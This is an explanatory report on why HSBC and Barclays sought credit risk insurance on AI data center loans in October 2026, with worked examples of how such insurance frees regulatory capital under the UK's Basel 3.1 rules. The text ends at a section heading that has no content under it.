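# Why HSBC and Barclays sought insurance on AI data center loans in October 2026

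## What is a data center loan, and how can a bank insure one?

In late October 2026, the London-based banks HSBC and Barclays were asking insurers whether they would cover losses on loans for AI data centers, according to *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* (Duarte and Baigorri, 2026) and *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Claims Journal, 2026). Both banks' talks were at an early stage, and neither report mentions a signed policy.

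A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. A data center loan pays to build or run one, and the borrower usually repays it from rent that a technology company has agreed to pay. That tenant is often a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta or Oracle. Hyperscalers also borrow in their own names, but they rent many of the buildings they use, and the owners of those buildings need the loans.

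### From construction to refinancing

A developer sets up a new company to own a single data center project. Banks lend to that company and rely on the project's income for repayment. Bankers call this project finance, and they used it for power stations and toll roads long before data centers. If the project fails, the banks normally have no claim on the developer's other assets. In return, they get first claim on the site, the contracts and the rent.

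Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, follows this pattern. The developer, STACK Infrastructure, plans more than a gigawatt of computing capacity there, with money from funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Oracle is the tenant, as Pitcock (2026) confirmed on the company's behalf in *Oracle advances American AI innovation in New Mexico*. The county's *Updated Community Development Agreement* (2025) is with a group of Delaware companies, with names like Red Chiles B and Yucca Growth Infrastructure, rather than with Oracle or Blue Owl. According to Sun (2025), Blue Owl has typically financed Oracle's sites through companies of this kind, which own the buildings and lease them to Oracle.

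In November 2025 about 20 banks were lending the project roughly $18 billion, as Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) first reported. Four of them ran the deal: Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group. *Banks lend $18 billion for Oracle-tied data center project, Bloomberg News reports* (Biswas, 2025) gives the terms then under discussion, which may have differed from the final ones. The loan would run for four years, with two options to extend it by a year, at an interest rate 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight. An even split among 20 banks would give each a $900 million exposure to one site, which is a lot, and the four lead banks planned to sell parts of the loan to other banks and to institutional investors. Biswas names neither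 HSBC nor Barclays among the lenders.

Banks usually pay out a construction loan in stages, as the builders' bills arrive. The data center earns nothing while it is being built, so the interest has to come from the loan itself, the owner, or the future tenant. In New Mexico, the tenant, Oracle, seems to cover it. An unnamed source told Reuters that Oracle is responsible for the cost of the debt and pays a lower rent during development than after completion (*Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026). The same source put the stake of the owner, Blue Owl, at about $3 billion, which is about one-sixth the size of the banks' loan.

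Project Jupiter is due to open in 2028, and the full rent starts once it does. A four-year loan from late 2025 falls due in late 2029, or in late 2031 if the borrower uses both extensions. One to three years of rent will not pay back $18 billion, so the project company has to borrow from long-term lenders to pay off the banks. The banks are therefore lending largely on the expectation that other lenders will refinance the loan.

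Those later lenders examine the lease closely. One example is Polaris Forge 2, a smaller project in North Dakota whose developer, Applied Digital, sold $2.15 billion of five-year bonds in March 2026. *DC deals go short* (2026), an article in the project finance trade magazine PFI, reports that an Oracle subsidiary had signed a 15-year lease and that the rating agency Fitch judged the rent over that term sufficient to repay the debt. It also reports that the bondholders have first claim on nearly all of the project's assets and that a reserve account holds enough for six months of debt payments. Even so, Fitch and Moody's rated the bonds below investment grade.

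Some projects skip the bank loan and raise long-term money at the start. Bloomberg's *Oracle's US$16bil data centre financing wraps* describes how Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds for an Oracle campus in Saline Township, Michigan. The bonds mature in 2045, so the project does not need to refinance them for nearly two decades. They carry a 7.5 percent coupon, or about $1.05 billion of interest a year.

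### How the loan can fail

Delay is the most ordinary risk, and a project in New Mexico already faces it. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, citing possible delays in getting power to the site. A force majeure notice is a claim that events outside a company's control excuse it from a contractual duty. In mid-October the project faced another delayed permitting proceeding, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

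The notice is probably less serious for the banks than it sounds. Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances, according to the source who spoke to Reuters, and the notice prolongs the period of lower rent. The higher rent would start later but still run for its full planned term. Oracle said the project was on schedule, and Blue Owl said the financial commitments had not changed. If all of that is right, the banks will keep receiving their interest. But the loan's due date does not normally move when construction is delayed, so if a site opens a year late, the project company has a year less to build an operating record before it must find new lenders.

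A tenant can also withdraw. PFI reported that early in 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to use an 800-megawatt expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas, after financing trouble and changes in OpenAI's needs, and that Meta then considered taking the space. That expansion was still to come. Banks would be hurt far more if a tenant left a building they had already paid for, because the rent repays them and a replacement may want to pay less.

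Perhaps more often, the tenant stays but its finances get worse. Even a 15-year lease then becomes less secure, because it depends on the tenant's ability to pay. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk in July 2026, and banks later quoted the New Mexico loan below its face value, according to 高, in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*.

A project can also default because nobody will replace the construction loan when it falls due, even if it opened on time and its tenant is paying in full. The Michigan bonds sold only after months of stop-and-start negotiation, and one investor, Pimco, took about $10 billion of the $14 billion. Bloomberg links the long process to closer scrutiny of AI borrowing on Wall Street. Refinancing $18 billion at the Michigan bonds' 7.5 percent rate would mean $1.35 billion of interest a year, which the project's income, or Oracle, would have to cover.

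Finally, the equipment loses value. Chip makers release faster AI processors every year or two, while leases and long-term bonds run for 15 or 20 years. The risk to the lender depends on what the loan paid for. In many deals, the tenant brings its own servers and the bank finances the land, the building, and the power and cooling systems, which age slowly. In others, the chips are part of the collateral, and a bank that has to seize and sell them after four years may get little. Even a sound building can lose value if its power and cooling systems suit only one generation of machines.

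### Why a bank needs capital against the loan

Banks lend mostly money from depositors and bondholders, who expect to be repaid in full even if the bank's loans lose money. Regulators therefore require every bank to fund part of its lending with money that can absorb losses. This is called regulatory capital, and most of it comes from shareholders. The bank lends it out along with the rest of its money, but shareholders cannot demand it back when a loan goes bad.

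The requirement depends on how risky the rules take each loan to be. A risk weight is the percentage of a loan that counts when the bank calculates the capital it needs. Multiply each of the bank's exposures by its risk weight, add up the results, and the total is the bank's risk-weighted assets. Take an invented loan of $400 million with a risk weight of 100 percent, and the 8 percent minimum in the international Basel standards:

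$400 million × 100% = $400 million of risk-weighted assets; $400 million × 8% = $32 million of capital.

With a risk weight of 50 percent, the bank would need $16 million of capital for the same loan. Actual requirements are higher than 8 percent because regulators add buffers to this minimum. The risk weight for a data center loan depends on the project and the method the bank uses.

Capital is expensive because shareholders want a higher return than depositors do, and a bank has a limited amount of it. A loan that uses $32 million of capital leaves $32 million less to support other loans. Claims Journal explains that lenders can free up capital by sharing the risk of loss with insurers or investors, then use that capital to bid for more business.

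### How the insurance works

Credit risk insurance, also called non-payment insurance, pays a lender an agreed percentage of its loss when a named borrower fails to pay. *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026), by the large insurance broker Gallagher, defines it as covering a borrower that refuses to pay as well as one that cannot. Insurers distinguish loans that finance a sale of goods from all other loans, including data center loans, which they call non-trade credit. Many insurers have different limits for the two types.

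The bank buys the policy, usually through a broker who places the cover with several insurers, each of which takes a share. In project finance, the policy normally names the project company as the borrower, so the bank can claim when that company misses a payment. Oracle's force majeure notice would not by itself lead to a claim, nor would a cut in Oracle's credit rating or a fall in the loan's market price. The insurers owe nothing as long as the project company keeps paying, even if it has to draw on reserves.

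The insured percentage is the share of any loss on the loan that the insurers bear. Insurers insist that the bank bear the rest, because a bank with its own money at stake has a reason to choose borrowers carefully and pursue repayment if they default. Barclays was reportedly seeking cover for more than 50 percent of some of its loans.

In exchange, the bank pays a premium, which insurers commonly price as a share of the loan's margin, the part of the interest rate above the benchmark. At the 2.5-point margin under discussion for New Mexico, a $400 million loan earns $10 million a year above the benchmark, and the bank would pay the insurer part of that. Gallagher reported in March 2026 that premiums, as a share of margin, had often fallen well below their historic levels as more insurers competed for the business. That finding covered the whole market for credit and political risk insurance,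 and insuring data center loans could well cost more.

When the borrower misses a payment, the bank notifies the insurers and a waiting period starts, commonly three to six months, so that the borrower can catch up and the lenders can negotiate. If the borrower still hasn't paid when the period ends, the bank files a claim with evidence of the debt and the default. The insurers check that the bank has kept to the terms of the policy. For example, the bank must have disclosed what it knew about the borrower at the outset, and it usually needs the insurers' consent before agreeing to major changes in the loan. The insurers then pay their percentage, in one sum or on the dates when the borrower should have paid. If the bank later recovers money from the borrower or from a sale of the site, it shares that money with the insurers in the same proportion.

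The bank keeps the insured loan, collects the interest and deals with the borrower. The borrower may not know that the policy exists. Many policies forbid the bank to disclose it, partly because a borrower that knew its lender was insured might try less hard to pay. The bank relies on the insurers' promise to pay, whereas in a significant risk transfer investors typically put up the money in advance.

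Credit risk insurance can pay a bank when the project company stops servicing its debt. It is separate from property insurance, which the building's owner buys to cover physical damage from causes such as fire or flood. If a storm wrecks the cooling system but the project company keeps paying its lenders, only the property insurers have a claim to settle. If the project company stops paying because the undamaged building has no tenant, the credit policy can pay but the property policy does not.

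Suppose the bank insures 60 percent of the $400 million loan, so the insurers cover $240 million and the bank keeps the risk on $160 million. If the loan falls due and the project company can neither refinance it nor repay any of it, the insurers pay the bank $240 million after the waiting period. If the banks then sell the site and this bank's share of the proceeds is $300 million, the insurers receive 60 percent of that share, or $180 million, and the bank keeps $120 million. The total loss on the loan is $100 million, of which the insurers bear $60 million and the bank $40 million, before counting premiums and any unpaid interest.

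## What did HSBC and Barclays do in October 2026?

Barclays had the larger plan. In the weeks before 29 October, it was asking insurers how willing they were to cover the credit risk on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried. HSBC was discussing insurance on several project finance deals, only some of them for AI. It was also working on a significant risk transfer (SRT), a deal in which investors take on some of the losses on a pool of loans while the bank keeps the loans.

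Nearly all of this comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously and described only talks. No insurer, price or signed policy has been made public. As far as is publicly known, both banks still bear the full risk of these loans.

Bloomberg reporter Esteban Duarte co-wrote the Barclays story, the HSBC story and a follow-up in November, so the three are not independent sources.

### Barclays

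Barclays had not decided on the size or timing of any deal, and it declined to comment.

The $10 billion figure is for the debt, and the insured amount would be smaller. One of the unnamed people told Bloomberg that Barclays wanted insurers to bear more than 50 percent of the credit risk on some of the loans. Insurers would cover $5 billion if they took exactly half of the risk on all $10 billion, or $2.5 billion if they did so on only half of that debt. Nobody has reported how many loans the percentage applied to, or what Barclays wanted for the others.

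A lender can insure only a loss that it could itself suffer, so Barclays presumably had, or expected to have, at least $10 billion of this debt. Some of that may be money it had promised but not yet lent, since construction loans are paid out in stages. Some may also have been for chips or power supply rather than buildings, since Claims Journal refers to "AI infrastructure" and "AI-linked facilities".

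Barclays was seeking insurance at a difficult time. The week before the story appeared, a market measure of Meta's credit risk had reached a record high because investors feared the company would borrow more to pay for its building plans. On 26 October Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund firm Citadel, said the credit market was "getting jammed" because it lacked a good way to offload the risks of AI borrowing. Some insurers had also indicated that they were close to their limits on data centers.

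Barclays would not discuss its own plans, but Andrew Ashman, who runs its loan arranging team for Asia and the Pacific, had said in an interview that banks in the region were reporting very high exposure to data centers. He expected them to favor borrowers they already knew, or deals that paid more. The interview appears in الاقتصادية's *باركليز* (2026), which the Saudi business newspaper published on 1 September. The article also cites Bloomberg figures showing a record $15 billion of data center loans in the region so far in 2026, 27 percent more than in the same period of 2025.

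Ashman's remarks are the closest thing to an on-the-record explanation from Barclays, but they fall well short of one. He was describing the market in which he arranges loans, mostly from the point of view of other banks. His remarks show that senior people at Barclays knew lenders were running short of room for data center loans, but he did not say whether Barclays itself was.

### HSBC

HSBC's effort became public earlier, on 18 September, when Bloomberg reported that the bank was in preliminary talks with investors about the SRT, which would cover more than $1 billion of loans for data centers and other AI infrastructure. The terms, including the size, could still change, and HSBC declined to comment, according to now財經's *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險*, a summary on a Hong Kong finance site. AI-related loans were still a small part of the SRT market. More banks were considering similar deals,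 according to 金融界's *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance site.

As with Barclays, the reported figure is the value of the loans. Investors in an SRT bear losses only up to the size of their slice. If they agreed to cover the first losses on a hypothetical $1 billion pool of HSBC loans, up to 10 percent of its value, they would have $100 million at risk.

The insurance talks came to light at the end of October. Duarte and Baigorri report that HSBC first asked whether insurers would cover a portfolio of only data center loans, then began preliminary discussions about the wider series of project finance deals. They do not say when HSBC made the first inquiry or why it changed its approach.

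One plausible explanation is that insurers did not want so much exposure to one industry at once, and a mixture of projects was easier to place. An insurer with little room left for data centers might still accept a few alongside, say, wind farms and toll roads. But HSBC may have wanted cover on its project finance lending in general, in which case the data centers were incidental. It is also unclear whether any of the loans in the SRT pool were among those HSBC discussed with insurers.

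This time an HSBC spokesperson responded, saying that the plans were part of the bank's normal portfolio management and that its exposure to data centers was small. That response more or less confirmed that the plans existed, so the evidence that HSBC was considering insurance is a little firmer than the evidence for Barclays, though much less is known about the amounts.

HSBC's chief financial officer, Pam Kaur, had made a similar point on the bank's 27 October earnings call, before the insurance talks became public. She said HSBC was "not a big player at all in the US in data center lending", that the same was true in Asia, and that the business was "not a significant part of our growth story". She did not mention Europe or the Middle East in that remark, but the spokesperson's later statement had no geographical limit.

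In June the chief executive, Georges Elhedery, had called HSBC "a big infrastructure financing house" and included data storage among its themes, according to the transcript in HSBC's *Goldman Sachs European Financials Conference* (2026). His emphasis differed from Kaur's, but the two statements are compatible, because infrastructure also covers power, transport and much else, and a bank can be large in the whole field while lending little to data centers. Elhedery was presenting the bank to investors when AI lending sounded like an opportunity. By late October investors were more worried about it, and Kaur had a reason to emphasize how little of it HSBC did.

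The known numbers support her view. HSBC (2026) reported total assets of $3,445 billion at the end of September, so a $1 billion loan pool is about 0.03 percent of its balance sheet. The bank's total data center lending could be several times larger than the pool and still be a small share of its assets.

A small total can still include very large loans. If the New Mexico loan were split evenly among its lenders, each bank's share would be about $900 million, nearly as large as HSBC's whole SRT pool. A bank with only a few such loans has good reason to insure part of them, because a single default would matter.

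### The third-quarter results

Both banks had published results shortly before the stories appeared, Barclays on 22 October and HSBC on 27 October. HSBC's *3Q 2026 update* (2026) does not report data center lending separately, but it is more useful for judging how much the bank needed capital.

A bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio is its shareholders' capital, after some adjustments, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. HSBC's ratio fell by 0.2 percentage points during the quarter to 13.9 percent, just under its target range of 14 to 14.5 percent. Growth in risk-weighted assets, a fall in the value of some debt instruments and a share buyback all contributed. Insurance that reduces risk-weighted assets would raise the ratio.

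HSBC did not appear to need that help urgently. It expected new capital rules, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, to add roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to its capital ratio, which would raise the September figure to 14.3 or 14.4 percent, inside the target range. The bank also planned to buy back up to another $1 billion of its own shares, which reduces its capital. Management would probably not have planned this if a shortage of capital were forcing it to insure its loans.

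Barclays was in a similar position. It still expected to end the year with a CET1 capital ratio of 13 to 14 percent, and analysts expected 14.2 percent, slightly above that range, according to 杨 (2026), in *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*.

The group's ratio can hide pressure on capital in a subsidiary. Barclays Bank PLC, the subsidiary that contains most of the investment bank, had a CET1 ratio of 12.4 percent at the end of September, according to the notice announcing Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026). Subsidiaries have their own requirements, so this lower figure alone does not indicate a problem. But that subsidiary probably holds large corporate loans, and its managers have to ration capital even when the group has enough.

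The figures make it unlikely that either bank was trying to fix a weak capital position. Capital could still have been a motive, because a bank above its target may want to earn more from the capital it has.

### After October

On 12 November, *Marsh Says Fed Should Ease Up on Banks That Insure AI Loans* (Duarte and Johnson, 2026) reported that Barclays "has been looking" for this insurance and that HSBC "has explored" doing the same. It mentioned no completed deal, no change in size and no decision by either bank to drop the idea. The different tenses are weak evidence that Barclays was still looking and HSBC had stopped, because they appear in a background sentence.

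The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Banks rarely publicize this kind of insurance, and their regulatory reports normally give totals for guarantees and similar protection, not individual policies. If Barclays insured a few loans in November, the news might come out through another unnamed source, or not at all. An SRT is somewhat harder to keep quiet because the bank has to offer it to investors.

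### Which motives have a source?

Barclays has given no public reason. According to the opening sentence of the Bloomberg story, it wanted to make room for more lending as hyperscalers need more and more money. That sentence doesn't attribute the aim to anyone, but the story relies on unnamed people throughout, so they are presumably the source. Duarte and Baigorri report that HSBC wanted to hedge its exposure, but all insurance does that, so this doesn't explain why HSBC wanted it.

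Both stories also mention that insurance can free up regulatory capital, but only as a general explanation of the product. Neither cites anyone at the banks, named or unnamed, as saying that this was why the banks sought insurance.

Banks also buy the same cover for other purposes. American banks generally get no capital relief from it, yet more of them are using it to cap their exposure to certain borrowers or industries, according to Duarte and Johnson. Their source, Azi Larsen, a managing director at Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, said these banks find the insurance worth trying even without the relief. Marsh has an interest in describing demand as strong, because it arranges such policies and is lobbying American regulators to grant the relief. Her basic point is still sound, because you can't tell just from a bank's interest in insurance whether it wants capital relief,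 room under an exposure limit, or protection from a loan it has begun to doubt.

| Basis for the motive | Barclays | HSBC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the bank | None (declined to comment) | Normal portfolio management |
| Reported by Bloomberg, relying on unnamed people | Making room for more lending | Hedging its data center exposure |
| Inferred from how the insurance works | Lower capital requirements; staying within limits on a borrower or industry; protection against existing loans going bad | The same |

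The motives in the bottom row can all apply to a single policy. If Barclays insures half of a loan, it may need less capital, have more room to lend to the same tenant, and lose less if the project fails. Bankers in different departments might each cite a different one of these benefits as the reason for buying the policy.

HSBC's phrase is broad enough to fit any of them. Managing a portfolio normally includes saving capital, limiting loans to one industry and removing risks the bank no longer wants. The spokesperson was in effect denying that HSBC was doing anything unusual, and the small amounts involved make the denial believable.

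## How much capital would insurance free?

A bank that insures 60 percent of a $400 million construction loan could free about $37 million of capital under the standard UK risk weights that take effect on 1 January 2027. If the bank uses its own risk model for the loan, the saving might be closer to $12 million, and the premium could easily cost more than freeing that capital is worth. UK rules clearly allow the saving, but nobody outside HSBC and Barclays knows which case applies to their loans.

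Insurance frees capital through substitution, the rule that lets a bank apply the insurer's risk weight instead of the borrower's to the insured part of a loan. The uninsured part keeps the borrower's weight. A project company that owns a single unfinished data center normally has a much higher risk weight than a large insurer, so the bank needs less capital for the loan.

### Which policies count

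The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has no separate rules for credit insurance, so a bank has to show that its policy meets the rules for guarantees. *Basel 3.1* (2024), a briefing on the UK rules by the law firm Clifford Chance, says this "can be a headache for banks and insurers alike". But it also says it is well established that UK banks can count credit risk insurance in much the same way as a guarantee.

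In October 2026 the conditions came from the UK version of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. The protection must be direct, meaning that the bank has its own claim on the insurer. The insurer must have no right to cancel the policy unilaterally, shorten its term, or charge more because the borrower's finances have weakened. It must also pay promptly once the borrower misses a payment, without requiring the bank to pursue the borrower first.

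The regulation also requires the cover to be "clearly defined and incontrovertible". The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Credit risk mitigation* (2019), the guidance that applied in October 2026, interprets this to mean that the wording must leave the insurer "no practical scope" to dispute or reduce what it owes.

An ordinary insurance policy can still meet this requirement, even though it lets the insurer refuse a claim if the bank hid something important, because the regulation focuses on clauses outside the bank's control. A bank can control whether it discloses what it knows, pays its premiums on time and keeps the uninsured share of the loan. The guidance treats these duties as risks the bank must manage, and they don't disqualify the policy. But a bank that breaks one of them could find out after a default that it has neither the insurance nor the capital it would otherwise have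 held against the loan.

The usual waiting period of three to six months raises a similar question, because a bank that waits half a year has arguably not been paid promptly. The regulator's guidance doesn't set a maximum number of days. The industry once worried about this much more. *Are you a credit insurer?* (2018), a briefing written during a consultation on the guidance, warned that some of the regulator's proposals would make many traditional credit insurance policies ineligible. Clifford Chance later described the practice as well established, which suggests that most of the market survived.

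A policy must also be enforceable in every relevant jurisdiction, including at least the one whose law governs the policy and the one where the insurer is incorporated. A bank normally shows this with a written opinion from independent lawyers. The guidance explicitly requires such an opinion for netting agreements, which let two parties offset what they owe each other. For guarantees, it states only that the bank should satisfy itself that the guarantee is enforceable and consider how easy enforcement would be in practice. The legal work could take some time for a loan in New Mexico that is arranged in New York and insured in London by several companies.

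Even an eligible policy may not count in full. If it covers the loan's principal but not the interest, the bank has to count the protection at a lower value. Under Pillar 2, the supervisor can also demand extra capital from an individual bank if it thinks the insurer might delay paying a claim or the bank might break the policy's terms. The saving under the general rules is therefore an upper limit.

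### What changes on 1 January 2027

Basel 3.1 is the last part of the international capital standards that regulators agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. The UK had planned to introduce it in January 2026 but put it off for a year, partly because it was unclear when other major countries would adopt it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) contains the final rules and confirms the start date of 1 January 2027. Its credit risk policy is substantively the same as in *PS9/24*, the near-final version from September 2024, which explains the reasoning in much more detail.

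HSBC and Barclays were therefore talking to insurers roughly two months before the rules changed. The new rules would apply for most of the term of any policy they signed that autumn.

The conditions for a valid policy change only slightly. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Credit risk mitigation* (2024), the near-final revision of the guidance, explicitly says for the first time that banks may treat credit insurance as protection. A new condition rules out any policy that the insurer can change unilaterally to the bank's disadvantage. Banks complained that they would have to check every existing contract, so the regulator exempted older policies until July 2028. It chose that date before the one-year delay.

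The weights change more. In October 2026 the standardized approach, under which the regulator sets the weights, had no category for project finance, so a loan to an unrated project company normally had a weight of 100 percent, like a loan to any other unrated company. From January the weight is 130 percent before the project is operating and 100 percent afterward, or 80 percent if the operating project meets a set of tests for high quality.

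The Prudential Regulation Authority defended the 130 percent figure with data from the rating agency Moody's. In bad years, about 7 percent of project finance loans in their first two years defaulted. That rate was higher than for companies rated Ba, just below investment grade, whose bonds have a weight of 100 percent. Compared with companies rated B, whose bonds have a weight of 150 percent, it was lower in the early 1990s but higher in the early 2000s. Lenders also lost more after a default on projects under construction than on finished ones. Taking both effects together, the regulator found that the data could support a construction weight twice the weight for operating projects, rather than the actual 30 percent higher.

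The regulator admitted that the evidence was limited. The project finance loans in the data date from 1983 to 2021, before the boom in AI data centers, so the data can't show whether a 130 percent risk weight is right for a loan that depends on one tenant and must be refinanced within four years.

The new UK rules also let a bank apply a guarantee to loans it weights by slotting, a method in which the bank places each project in one of a few supervisory categories, each with its own risk weight. Clifford Chance reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's bank regulator, had implied that this might not be allowed. The UK regulator describes its new rule as an extension of substitution. If either bank slots its data center loans, it will have a firmer claim to capital relief in 2027 than it had during the talks.

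### The $400 million loan

Take the invented $400 million loan from earlier and suppose that the bank uses the standardized weights, the data center is still under construction, and the new rules are in force. Without insurance:

$400 million × 130% = $520 million of risk-weighted assets.

If the bank insures 60 percent, the other $160 million keeps its 130 percent weight, which gives $208 million of risk-weighted assets. The amount added by the insured $240 million depends on the insurer's credit rating, because UK rules treat an insurer as an ordinary rated company. The Basel standards give a company rated AA- or higher a weight of 20 percent, and one rated from A+ to A- a weight of 50 percent. Many of the insurers in this market are in one of these two bands.

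With an insurer weighted at 20 percent: $208 million + $48 million = $256 million.

With an insurer weighted at 50 percent: $208 million + $120 million = $328 million.

The insurance therefore removes $264 million of risk-weighted assets with the stronger insurer or $192 million with the weaker one. At the 8 percent Basel minimum, that frees $21 million or $15 million of capital. Banks hold more than the minimum, so a ratio of 14 percent, the bottom of HSBC's target range and the top of Barclays', is more realistic. At that ratio, the loan needs $72.8 million of capital without insurance, and the policy frees $37 million or $27 million of it.

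The bank could use the larger saving to support about $203 million of new loans of the same kind without raising capital. If capital limits Barclays' lending, this is probably how insurance would make room for more loans.

The bank pays a premium for the insurance every year. At a margin of 2.5 percentage points, the insured $240 million earns $6 million a year above the benchmark rate. Nobody has published a premium for a data center loan, so this example assumes that the insurers take half of the margin, or $3 million. It also assumes that each dollar of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year more than a dollar of borrowed money. Freeing $37 million of capital is then worth $3.7 million a year, and the bank gains $0.7 million after the premium. With the weaker insurer, the freed capital is worth only $2.7 million a year, and the bank loses $0.3 million.

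These results depend heavily on the two assumptions. The bank would be better off in both cases if insurers charged a third of the margin, and worse off in both if they charged two-thirds.

The premium also buys protection against losses. In the Moody's data, young projects defaulted at a rate of around 1 percent a year in normal times, and the loss after a default during construction was 27.5 percent. At those rates, the bank could expect claims on the insured $240 million to average about $0.7 million a year, enough to turn the small loss with the weaker insurer into a small gain. A bank that thinks AI data centers are riskier than the projects in Moody's records would value the cover more.

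### Supervisory categories and banks' own models

For most of their corporate lending, large banks have permission to use internal models or, for many specialized loans, the slotting categories, and they use these instead of the standardized weights. Both methods often give a weight below 130 percent, so insurance would free less capital.

Insurance reduces risk-weighted assets by the insured amount multiplied by the difference between the loan's risk weight and the insurer's. If the loan's weight is 70 percent and the insurer's is 50 percent, insuring $240 million removes only $48 million of risk-weighted assets. If the weights are equal, the insurance saves no capital.

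In slotting, the bank judges a project on factors such as its finances, its contracts and the lenders' claim on its assets. The Basel weights for project finance are 70 percent for a "strong" project, 90 percent for "good", 115 percent for "satisfactory" and 250 percent for "weak". The UK is adding a lower-weighted category for projects substantially stronger than "strong". A data center with a long lease to a highly rated hyperscaler could do well, while one that depends on an AI startup's growth would probably do worse.

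For slotted loans, the insurer must have a rating from an outside agency. Banks asked to use their own internal ratings of insurers, but the Prudential Regulation Authority refused because it wanted to keep the rules simple and consistent between banks.

Under the most sophisticated method, the bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default within a year and, if it has permission, what share of the loan it would lose. The Basel formula turns these estimates into a weight. Suppose the bank's estimates match the Moody's averages of a 1 percent chance of default and a 27.5 percent loss. A loan with two and a half years left would then have a weight of about 56 percent, less than half the standardized figure.

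For the insured part, the bank replaces the borrower's chance of default with the insurer's, say 0.05 percent. If it uses a fixed loss rate of 45 percent, the weight is about 20 percent and the insurance frees $12 million of capital. As the regulator describes the new formula, the bank can also use the loan's own loss rate, which here would lower the weight to 12 percent and free $15 million. The weight is somewhat higher for very large insurers, because the formula treats big financial firms as more likely to get into trouble together.

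For each method, the table assumes that 60 percent of a $400 million loan is insured, the capital ratio is 14 percent, and the premium is $3 million a year. The last column leaves out expected claims.

| Treatment of the loan | Loan's risk weight | Capital freed, insurer at 20% | Capital freed, insurer at 50% | Yearly result after premium, insurer at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized, under construction | 130% | $37.0 million | $26.9 million | +$0.7 million |
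| Slotting, satisfactory | 115% | $31.9 million | $21.8 million | +$0.2 million |
| Standardized, operating | 100% | $26.9 million | $16.8 million | −$0.3 million |
| Slotting, good | 90% | $23.5 million | $13.4 million | −$0.6 million |
| Standardized, operating, high quality | 80% | $20.2 million | $10.1 million | −$1.0 million |
| Slotting, strong | 70% | $16.8 million | $6.7 million | −$1.3 million |
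| Bank's own model | about 56% | $12.4 million | Not applicable | −$1.8 million |

The third row also describes an unrated construction loan under the standardized approach in October 2026. The new rules therefore make that loan more expensive to hold without insurance, and the insurance more valuable.

The table doesn't account for the lower premium a safer loan should have. An insurer that agreed with the bank's own model would charge much less than half of the margin. But insurers judge the risk themselves, and if they thought data centers were riskier than the bank's model estimates, the bank would pay a high premium for a small saving in capital.

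A bank can also change its method. DZ Bank, a German lender, moved €8.6 billion of risk-weighted assets in project finance from slotting to a model-based approach after its regulators agreed, according to Walker (2026), in *DZ Bank ditches slotting approach for project finance exposures*. If such a change lowers a loan's risk weight, insurance on that loan may no longer be worth its premium.

Basel 3.1 also introduces an output floor, which can increase the reduction in risk-weighted assets that a bank gets from insurance. The floor stops a bank's own models from cutting its total risk-weighted assets below a set percentage of what the standardized weights would produce. That percentage rises in stages to 72.5. For a bank at the full floor, insuring the $400 million construction loan would lower the total by 72.5 percent of $264 million, or about $191 million, even if its own model showed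 a saving of only $88 million. HSBC expects the new rules to raise its capital ratio, so the floor is probably not a pressing problem for it yet.

### Why the real saving may be smaller

Banks pay out construction loans in stages, and they need less capital for money they have promised but not yet lent. The Basel standards count 40 percent of most undrawn commitments. If the bank has paid out $100 million of the $400 million, the loan counts as $220 million, and insuring 60 percent of it saves about $145 million of risk-weighted assets. The saving reaches $264 million only when the borrower has drawn all the money. If the project then opens on time, the risk weight drops from 130 to 100 percent soon afterward, and the saving shrinks.

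An operating data center could get the 80 percent weight if it met the Basel standards' tests for high quality. One test is that if a project depends on a single company for its revenue, that company must itself have a weight of 80 percent or less. Oracle, which S&P rates one step above junk, would pass with a weight of 75 percent. One more downgrade would raise its weight to 100 percent, and a project that relied on its rent would lose the lower weight. The insurance would then save more capital, but insurers would also be charging more for new policies or declining to write them.

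The capital saving also depends on the length of the policy. The New Mexico construction loan was to run for four years, with two one-year extension options. If the borrower can extend without the bank's agreement, the loan's term under the rules is the longest possible one, capped at five years, and a four-year policy gets only partial credit. Under the Basel formula, about $189 million of the $240 million would count as insured, and the saving would fall from $264 million to $208 million. A bank would therefore want its insurers to commit to covering the extensions from the start.

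A downgrade of the insurer would also hurt the bank. If the insurer fell from AA- to A+, its risk weight would rise from 20 to 50 percent, and the bank would need another $10 million of capital for the same loan, even if the borrower's finances hadn't changed. Banks can limit the effect by splitting a policy among several insurers, as they usually do. Reinsurance, where one insurer passes the risk to another, doesn't solve the problem, because the rules recognize indirect guarantees of this kind only from governments and central banks. The capital requirement therefore depends on the rating of the company that issued the policy.

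A bank might also have to classify some data center loans as property lending rather than project finance, because a data center is a building that somebody rents. According to Clifford Chance, the new standardized weight for buying land and building commercial property on it is generally 150 percent. At that weight, insuring 60 percent of the $400 million loan with the stronger insurer would free about $44 million of capital. The loan's classification could therefore affect the amount freed as much as the choice of insurer does.

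All these calculations assume that the insurers bear 60 percent of every dollar lost. If they covered only losses above or below a certain amount, the bank would instead have to use the rules for securitization, which also govern significant risk transfers.

### The industry's case for better treatment

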